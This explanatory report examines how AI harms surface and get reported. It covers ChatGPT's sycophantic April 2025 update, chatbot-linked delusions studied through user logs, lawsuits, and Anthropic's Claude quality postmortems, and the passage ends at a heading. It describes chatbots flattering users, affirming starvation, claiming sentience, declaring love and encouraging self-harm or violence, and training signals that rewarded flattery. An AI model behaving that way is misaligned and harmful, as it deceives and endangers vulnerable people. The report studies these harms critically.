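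They name three other limits. Reports mean little without figures on how many people use a model and for what. People must be able to recognise a reportable failure. A new reporting system also has to fit with existing ones, so that companies don't report the same event to several agencies.

The first of these should be easier to overcome for AI than it was for Essure, because a chatbot's developer can count its users and conversations almost exactly. The regulator would only need the power to demand the numbers. It still would not know what share of harmed users file a report, and with Essure that share evidently changed greatly once newspapers and lawyers became involved. Chatbot users can also attach a transcript, which is better evidence than a patient's memory of when her pain began. Investigators could then send the model the same messages to see whether the problem recurs, if the company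 has not replaced it by then.

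## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

An update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users. They had no reporting programme like the FDA's, but they complained on social media and on OpenAI's forum, and the company withdrew the update within days.

The update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, even false ones. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's main account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

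The software developer Willison (2025) relayed how a user proposed selling "shit on a stick" and ChatGPT praised the idea and advised investing $30,000. In a forum thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article citing Bloomberg, reports that when another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

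### What OpenAI checked before release

OpenAI used offline evaluations, expert testing, safety evaluations and an A/B test. For its most advanced models and for risky new products, the safety evaluations also include tests for catastrophic misuse and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
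| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some said it felt "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions about topics such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| Catastrophic misuse and red teaming | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and other severe risks | No result given |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage in a small group | Users seemed to like it |

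None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk internally for some time, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged flattery. The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. A change in tone and style bothered them, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' unease should outweigh good scores and a favourable A/B test. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

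The AI researcher Lambert (2025) was more forgiving in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. He estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and noted that engineers are used to trusting what they can measure. In his experience, new models often seem a little odd for reasons that are hard to identify. If so, a company that cancelled a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy would also cancel many good updates.

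### From rollout to rollback

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update and finished on Friday.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, it was clear to staff that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
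- **Tuesday 29 April:** The company published its first explanation, as VentureBeat (2025) reported.
- **Friday 2 May:** It published the longer account.

OpenAI wrote that it had been watching "internal signals, including user feedback", so it is unclear how much the public complaints contributed to the decision. The complaints were at least prominent enough that the company thanked everyone who spoke up.

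OpenAI had a much easier decision than officials in Flint, where residents had waited almost 18 months for a change of water supply. Anyone could reproduce the fault by typing a prompt, the previous version was still available, and the company could restore it without admitting that anyone had been injured.

### How approval turned into flattery

OpenAI first trains a model to predict text and then to imitate good example answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to many prompts, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, so the model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal has.

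The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this could favor flattery. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the click signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the clicks 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

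In addition to the click signal, the update included changes meant to improve the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' clicks, and that GPT-4o could too easily earn a high score from it. He also cites the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens with thumbs-up clicks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had already described manipulative behaviour in models trained on simulated clicks, and attributed it more to the imperfect feedback than to the training method.

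Later evidence suggests that ratings do not explain sycophancy in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before any training on people's preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

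Even so, the click signal may still have contributed to the problem in April. Yang and colleagues studied where sycophancy first comes from, whereas OpenAI had to explain why one update made it noticeably worse. The study also looked at training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers rather than on live clicks. But if its result extends to larger models, removing the click signal would only return a model to its usual level of sycophancy.

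### Clicks and complaints

One kind of user feedback helped cause the fault, and another kind exposed it. A thumbs-up click records that one person liked one answer when it appeared, but not why, or whether that person still liked it a week later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on such short-term feedback.

A user who describes a complaint explains what they asked, what the model answered and what was wrong with the answer. Staff can investigate even if only one person complains. An answer can get a thumbs-up and still deserve a complaint. Someone who really wanted encouragement to starve might have approved of the affirmations about hunger, while the user who was only pretending to want it could see that they were dangerous.

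An A/B test that counts clicks cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose 10,000 people try each version and each rates one answer. The old version gets a thumbs-up from 70% of them. The new version is more flattering, and 99% of its users like it slightly better, which raises approval in that group to 74%. For the other 100 people, agreement is dangerous, perhaps because they are having a manic episode. Only 40% of them approve, and ten act on a bad idea that the old version would have challenged.

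Overall approval of the new version is 0.99 × 74% + 0.01 × 40%, or 73.7%. That is almost four percentage points higher than approval of the old version, far too large a difference to be due to chance, and a larger trial would confirm it. If the vulnerable users also enjoyed the flattery, the difference would be larger still. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so ten in every 10,000 would be 500,000 people.

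### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would test for sycophancy before release, give expert testers more influence and sometimes let volunteers try a new version first. It also said it would tell users about subtle updates and their known limitations.

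OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released with the model that August, is the best evidence that the company kept one of these promises. OpenAI had begun to score answers for sycophancy and use the score in training. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

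Training a model on a score can improve the score more than the behaviour, so outside evidence is valuable. The data company Surge AI had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 without knowing which was which. They marked GPT-4o as sycophantic 9% of the time and GPT-5 2%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, agreed that GPT-5 had changed but wrote that its sycophancy "still isn't great". *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models and gave GPT-5.4 a fairly low or moderate score, Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lowest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro one of the highest.

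OpenAI also extended its work to users in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that cut unsatisfactory answers by 65–80% on the company's own measure.

The other promises are harder to check. OpenAI does not seem to have published an example of a launch it blocked over a model's behaviour, or of a volunteer trial of the kind it described. A company would not normally announce a cancelled launch, so OpenAI may have kept these promises, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

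### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored it for paying users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. The campaign's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called this a "calculated breach of trust", citing earlier promises about how long the model would last and how much notice users would get. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions.

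OpenAI had withdrawn the April version more than three months before the first protest, so these users were defending a different version of GPT-4o and did not necessarily want the flattery back. But the version they defended was still more sycophantic than GPT-5.

They gave several reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user called it a partner in a creative business and said that losing it without notice was a serious blow. Others objected to having no choice, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

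In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the hashtag through March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Among the posts that made a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o. An AI model sorted the posts, and its accuracy has not been fully checked. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, and Lai's from 381, so neither study shows what most ChatGPT users wanted.

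An article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), cites a Forbes report that autistic users relied on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and put them into words. Other users had become attached quickly. The Star's *The day ChatGPT went cold* (2025) describes a composer in Paris who first used ChatGPT in July to identify flowers and was soon discussing traumas from his youth with it, weeks before the model changed.

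Campaigners often said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. Empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. The newer model was better at recognising a crisis but more likely to give advice best left to professionals. On early messages from a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the danger, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

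That is good evidence that GPT-4o was less safe in a crisis, but weaker evidence that users imagined the loss. An AI model assigned the scores, using the researchers' own commercial product. The scores were also so close to the maximum that they left little room for differences. GPT-5-mini was smaller than the model that had replaced GPT-4o for most users.

In Surge AI's blind comparison, evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%. If people had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight, though Surge AI called this a clear preference. Still, the nearly even split means that many people liked GPT-4o better without knowing which model they were using.

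OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to 量子位, campaigners replied that free users could not choose it and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5. They were right that the figure understates demand. If 5% of users could choose GPT-4o, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1% of that is 800,000 people. The main petition had 23,930 signatures by October 2026.

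In April, users complained that ChatGPT was too flattering, and in August many complained that it had become too cold. OpenAI could not satisfy everyone with a single personality. The company says the August protests led it to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personable and to add settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Such settings work well when users differ only in taste, but they do little to help a user who prefers a tone that is harming them. In lawsuits, families alleged that GPT-4o did this kind of harm by contributing to delusions and suicides.

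## Chatbot-related delusions and the Human Line Project

In March 2025 a man in Quebec City emailed his family to say he had used ChatGPT to develop a sentient AI capable of love. Within a week he had cut off all of them except Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old business coach whose help he wanted. His family called the police, who found that he seemed not to have eaten or slept in days and took him to a psychiatric hospital. *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025) describes screenshots in which the man told the chatbot he was locked in for 21 days, and the chatbot wrote that it would never leave him. According to Brisson, the man had no history of mental illness.

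Brisson looked for help and found little. He searched Reddit for people with similar stories and sent them questionnaires. He got about ten replies in the first week, and six of them described a death or a hospital stay. At the end of March, while his relative was still on the ward, he founded the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say a chatbot has harmed them and for their families.

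Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, was one of the people he wrote to. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) recounts how Brooks asked ChatGPT a question about pi in May 2025 and came to believe that he and the chatbot had invented mathematics that could break encryption. When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, ChatGPT replied that this gave him a unique perspective. He warned government authorities in Canada and the United States, and began to doubt the story when nobody answered. Then Google's chatbot, Gemini, told him it was impossible. Brooks says he had no earlier mental health problems.

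OpenAI's sycophantic update of late April cannot explain either case. The man in Quebec fell ill a month before OpenAI released it, and Brooks's trouble began after the company withdrew it.

### How the group finds its cases

Staff and volunteers search Reddit and other forums for accounts of harm and send questionnaires to the people involved or their relatives. The questions include whether the person has lost a job or been hospitalised, whether they think the AI is conscious, and how their behaviour has changed since they started talking to it. Other people find the group through the press. A man in upstate New York read a newspaper article about Brooks and recognised his own experience in it. He had already spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI.

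The group had documented more than 240 cases by late November 2025. By March 2026 it had helped 357 people (Patriquin, 2026, *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds*), and the total has probably risen since. If the two figures are roughly comparable, the group added about 30 cases a month throughout. That steady pace may depend more on how many stories a few volunteers can handle than on how often new cases occur.

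The support group meets on the chat platform Discord. Michigan Public puts its membership at around 200, and The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* at about 400. Supporters of AI trolled early versions of the group, so moderators now vet who can take part. Vetting keeps out hecklers but doesn't confirm that each member's story is true. Some members are recovering from delusions, and others are relatives who may never have used a chatbot. One co-founder joined after his wife came to believe she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT, and their marriage ended.

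These accounts covered things that company tests did not. OpenAI's baseline safety tests did not yet include psychosis, mania or emotional reliance. The tests scored a model's answers, while respondents to the questionnaires described what had happened to a person over weeks. Anthropic had estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were for emotional support, advice or companionship, but that figure did not measure how those users fared afterwards.

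The questionnaires had weaknesses too. Brisson wrote to people who had already posted about delusions, and those with the worst experiences may have been the most willing to reply, so six severe outcomes among ten replies can't show how common such outcomes are among typical users. The answers also came from people in distress, or from relatives who had seen only part of the conversation.

### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

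Transcripts are better evidence of what the chatbots wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers advertised a survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and the Human Line Project supplied further logs with identifying details removed. Brisson says the group referred 12 of the 19 people. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were not easy to process, or showed no evidence of delusions.

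They read the material and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain. The codes for chatbots include flattery, claims to be sentient, declarations of love, and encouragement of self-harm or violence. The codes for users include delusional beliefs, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. There were too many messages to label by hand, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, with the three preceding messages as context.

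To check the model, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves. Their labels matched the model's 77.9% of the time, but yes-or-no labels often match by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here chance alone would produce about 49% agreement. The actual agreement was about 29 percentage points higher, out of a possible 51, which gives a kappa of 0.566. Agreement among the human raters was only slightly higher, at 0.613 on a similar measure.

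An average kappa of 0.566 is adequate for broad patterns, but agreement was poor for some codes. For messages in which a chatbot misrepresents its abilities, the model's kappa was 0.08, so findings about that code deserve little weight. Two researchers also read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, and used only the confirmed messages in the analysis.

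Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and did so in 18 of the 19 logs. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of messages, for instance by telling someone that their idea was the kind that becomes worth billions.

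Moore and colleagues report some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one part of their paper and more than 80% in another. Both figures are hard to interpret because the codes for sycophancy include restating what the user just said. Chatbots also do that in ordinary conversations, and the study included none for comparison.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore told Patriquin that it can look as if chatbots have discovered a way to keep people talking. But a user who is already absorbed is more likely both to declare love and to keep typing, so the correlation doesn't show that romantic messages prolonged the conversations.

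The researchers also measured how chatbots responded to users in crisis. A response could fall under more than one heading.

| What the user expressed | Chatbot acknowledged the feelings | Chatbot discouraged harm | Chatbot encouraged or assisted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal or self-harming thoughts (69 messages) | 66.2% | 56.4% | 9.9% |
| Violent thoughts about others (82 messages) | 59.6% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

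The last figure is uncertain because another passage in the paper gives it as 17%. Even the lower figure is alarming, though it comes from a few dozen messages and perhaps only a handful of people. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

### What cases chosen for harm can establish

A sample like this can show how a delusional conversation unfolds, which a count of users cannot. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Many feared that an update would erase "their" chatbot and invented rituals to carry its memory from one conversation to the next. A company could turn such patterns into test conversations, and a single clear transcript is enough to prove that a model can encourage a delusion. Journalists had also investigated several of the cases and confirmed the events described in the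 logs.

The study cannot show how common such conversations are, because the researchers left out logs without delusions. Its results would be the same if a million other people had equally long and flattering conversations and came to no harm.

The study also cannot show that a chatbot made anyone ill. The researchers had no diagnoses or medical histories, and only four participants gave their age or sex. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may talk to a chatbot for twelve hours a day because of the illness. People have also long had delusions about new technology. As early as 1919, psychiatrists described patients who believed an "influencing machine" controlled them. A delusion about AI is therefore weak evidence that AI caused it. The transcripts do show that chatbots often agreed with beliefs they should have questioned, which could make an illness worse, whatever its cause.

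### From 0.07% to 560,000 people

OpenAI, which had data on all its users, estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people.

That figure counts people whose messages look like signs of illness, though it is often quoted as a number of victims. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, and some may have received a sensible answer and gone to a doctor. To estimate harm, OpenAI would need to know what happened to these people afterwards. To estimate how much of the illness ChatGPT caused, the company would also need to know how many similar people fall ill without using the chatbot.

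The estimate of 560,000 could be far off even as a count of people with symptoms. When a condition is this rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases, and OpenAI's announcement gives no false-alarm rate. Suppose that 0.02% of users, or 160,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the software detects 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, it will flag 144,000 people correctly and about 400,000 by mistake. The total of about 544,000 would be close to the published estimate, but nearly three-quarters of the people flagged would show no signs of either condition.

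The estimate could also be too low. The software may miss a psychiatric emergency in someone who calmly discusses a mathematical breakthrough, as Brooks did. And a weekly figure excludes people whose crises fell in other weeks, so the number affected over a year would be higher.

OpenAI separately estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, which would be 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

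Dividing the 357 people known to the Human Line Project by OpenAI's figure of 560,000 wouldn't give a reporting rate. Over a year, the group counted people who say a chatbot harmed them, whether or not it was ChatGPT. OpenAI's figure covers only ChatGPT users with possible symptoms in one week.

### Why outsiders lack the denominator

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, propose studying AI as epidemiologists study air pollution, by measuring people's exposure to it and tracking their health. They find that outsiders currently can't do either. Drug companies and polluters must report data to governments, which gives researchers an independent source, but AI companies keep their usage records private and so control the evidence about their own products.

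Access to those records would not be enough, because they cover only people who use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying smoking with data on cigarette buyers alone. To find out whether heavy chatbot use raises the risk of psychosis, researchers would need to compare heavy users with similar people who use chatbots little or not at all. OpenAI knows how much its users type but usually not whether they end up in hospital, and hospitals rarely know how much their patients used a chatbot.

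No nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes, and existing surveys are too small to detect rare illnesses. The American survey that Parikh and colleagues use to describe who uses AI had 1,163 respondents. If 0.07% of people had symptoms, a sample that size would be expected to include less than one case. Chatbots also change during any long study, as ChatGPT did several times in 2025, so people followed for a year have not all used the same version.

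Hospital records partly avoid this problem. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had noticed more patients with delusions about AI, and a team led by Zachary Bergson searched the centre's records for words such as "ChatGPT". Three raters then read the notes of patients with psychosis, as described in the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. According to the published results, reported in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 28 of the 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026 had psychosis linked to their use of a chatbot, or about 1 in 7,700.

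Another 28 patients had delusions about AI, but there was no sign that they had used a chatbot. Someone collecting alarming stories about AI could easily have counted them as victims. Among the patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use, the raters judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of cases and had rarely set off new ones. For 61% of these patients, it was their first episode of psychosis. This fits the idea that chatbots are most dangerous to people who are just becoming ill and are looking for an explanation of what is happening to them.

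The Vanderbilt count is probably too low because it includes only patients whose clinicians recorded their chatbot use. The researchers point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The timing suggests a possible link, but the period after the release made up more than half of the study, many more people were using chatbots by then, and press reports gave clinicians a reason to ask about chatbot use.

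A Danish team searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, PsyPost reports. The team found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have been harmful, about 1 in 1,400. The rate is higher than Vanderbilt's, but the Danish team looked for any harm to mental health, not only psychosis. Neither rate measures how many chatbot users become ill, because both are shares of psychiatric patients. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to match patients' chat logs with their medical histories, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

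### The tests OpenAI built

Along with its estimate, OpenAI announced new evaluations, including one of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions. The version of GPT-5 in use since August behaved as the company wanted in 27% of them, and the October version in 92%. On a similar test about suicide and self-harm, which the company had been working on for longer, the score rose from 77% to 91%. The 27% score supports the Human Line Project's complaint, because OpenAI released the August version as its default model more than four months after Brisson founded the group.

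The size of the improvement is less certain. On the psychosis test, unsatisfactory answers fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%. In real conversations, OpenAI estimated a drop of 65%. Mental health clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o found 39% fewer bad answers. Part of the gap exists because the clinicians compared the new model with a different predecessor, but the software that graded the first test may also have passed too many bad answers. The clinicians' grades are an imperfect standard too, since they agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71–77% of the time.

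OpenAI also tested very long conversations about suicide and self-harm and reported over 95% reliability. OpenAI gave no separate score for long conversations involving delusions, where Brooks and others say their problems arose.

In March 2026 researchers led by Elaine Shen published an independent test of ChatGPT's answers to prompts with psychotic content. Every version they tested gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers too often to be acceptable in a clinical or public health setting, according to Psychiatric News. Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy and delusional content in their participants' conversations with GPT-5, but they had too few GPT-5 conversations to say whether it was better than GPT-4o.

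### Newspapers, attorneys general and courts

Press coverage came first. In June 2025, The New York Times wrote about people whom ChatGPT had sent "spiraling", and Brooks told the paper his story that summer. In August, OpenAI announced changes for users in distress, and in October it announced its new tests. The main wave of lawsuits and the letter from state officials came later.

News stories reach officials quickly, but they are a poor guide to what is typical. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* summarises a study of 71 articles about 36 mental health crises. Suicides and hospital stays dominated the coverage, and reporters often blamed the chatbot despite limited evidence.

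The Human Line Project also put people in touch with lawyers. In November 2025 Brooks and six others sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had caused delusions, breakdowns and suicides. OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was working with mental health experts. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Because they objected to the models' behaviour itself, they did not have to establish how many people had fallen ill or why.

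Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), those eight allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more, that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, and that the company misled consumers about its safety. They want product changes, penalties and damages. OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share the same lawyers and that large parts of their complaints are identical. The eight suits are therefore closer to one set of allegations than to eight separate investigations.

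Private lawsuits have also multiplied. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents Brooks, announced three more in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. By December there were 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some plaintiffs are neither users nor users' relatives. In British Columbia, the mother of a victim of the February 2026 Tumbler Ridge shootings alleges that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan them.

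The same people can appear in several of these sources. Brooks was the subject of a newspaper article, is a plaintiff, works for the Human Line Project, and helped Moore and colleagues find participants. An official who reads an article, a complaint and a research paper may mistake them for independent evidence when they partly describe the same few people.

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that the central question in the San Francisco cases, whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, was still undecided in late 2026. An earlier case against the chatbot company Character.AI, over the death of a 14-year-old, was settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. If the San Francisco cases continue, the plaintiffs can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal records, including some of the usage data that researchers cannot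 force it to release.

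## Complaints about Claude's declining quality, 2025 and 2026

In late summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's assistant Claude was getting worse. Both times the company eventually traced the problem to its own mistakes and, without a court order, published a postmortem, a technical account of what had gone wrong. Users also analysed their own logs, so both the complaints and the diagnosis are well documented. This makes the episodes worth studying, even though the harm was poor work and lost money rather than injury.

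### Three faults in August 2025

The first complaints looked like ordinary variation in a model's answers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic said in a status notice on 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had fixed two bugs, and it thanked users for detailed reports. It also denied ever lowering quality on purpose because of demand, which some users suspected it of doing. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), published on 17 September, describes three separate faults that overlapped.

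The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August engineers changed how they spread traffic across servers, and two days later the misrouted share reached 16%. If one message went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation usually did too.

The other two faults began on 25 August and affected how Claude chose the next token, a word or piece of a word. A wrong setting on some chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors. Separately, new code triggered a hidden bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and the shortcut sometimes discarded the most probable one. The same prompt could work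 once and fail the next time. Engineers had unknowingly been suppressing this bug since December 2024 with a workaround for another problem. They removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

The routing error looks more common when counted by user than by request. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% at the peak, but about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Google's cloud service, fewer than 4 requests in a million were misrouted and the other two faults did not occur, so a customer who used Claude there could accurately report that nothing had changed.

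### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline. Suppose Anthropic had run 1,000 test prompts through the public servers in mid-August. About eight would have reached the wrong server, and even if all eight had failed because of it, the score would have dropped by only 0.8 percentage points. If Claude normally passed 80% of the prompts, chance alone could move the score by 2.5 points either way.

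The company also found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A programming test that checks only whether the final code works can give full marks to a model that made and then corrected an error, although a real user would have waited longer and perhaps paid for the extra attempt.

Engineers also could not simply read the conversations that people were complaining about, because Anthropic's privacy controls limit when staff can see users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Someone who posted that Claude had become useless that week therefore gave the engineers nothing to examine. Summaries like those made by Clio, the company's monitoring tool, would probably omit the stray character or missing word that an engineer needs to see. Users could submit the conversation themselves, but a programmer working on an employer's confidential code may not be free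 to do so.

The reports also seemed to contradict one another, because each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them to that day's routine change to the servers.

### Three changes in spring 2026

The second episode concerned Claude Code, which can read, edit and run code on a programmer's computer. The model writes out reasoning before it acts, and a setting called effort controls how much. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

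| Change | In force | Whom it affected | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | People who kept the default | Slightly worse answers, much less waiting |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March to 10 April | People who resumed a session after more than an hour | Passed |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Claude Code users generally | No decline |

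Anthropic lowered the default effort because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. The company knew from its tests that this reduced quality, and it judged the loss worth accepting. Many users disagreed, and Anthropic later called the decision "the wrong tradeoff".

The second change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper and quicker by deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude went on editing files without a record of why it had made the previous edits, so it repeated itself and seemed forgetful. The bug probably also used up customers' allowances faster, since the system could no longer reuse stored text. The bug got past human and automated reviews, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it. After the investigation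 began, engineers needed over a week to find the cause.

The third change was an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks passed, a comparison using 500 separate tasks for each version would detect it only about one time in five, and a reliable comparison would need about 3,000 for each. Running the same tasks on both versions makes a drop easier to detect, but only if the tasks include the kind of work that the change damages. Anthropic's tests of the brevity instruction had shown no sign of a problem, whereas OpenAI had released its sycophantic update even though some testers were uneasy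 about it.

These causes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect resembled random noise. A programmer who had always chosen high effort would have noticed nothing until late March, and perhaps nothing then if she never left a session idle. A colleague on the default setting would have seen a decline in early March and another in late March after leaving a session idle. Someone who used the model directly through Anthropic's API would have seen no change. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but it could not at first distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

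### The evidence in 6,852 session files

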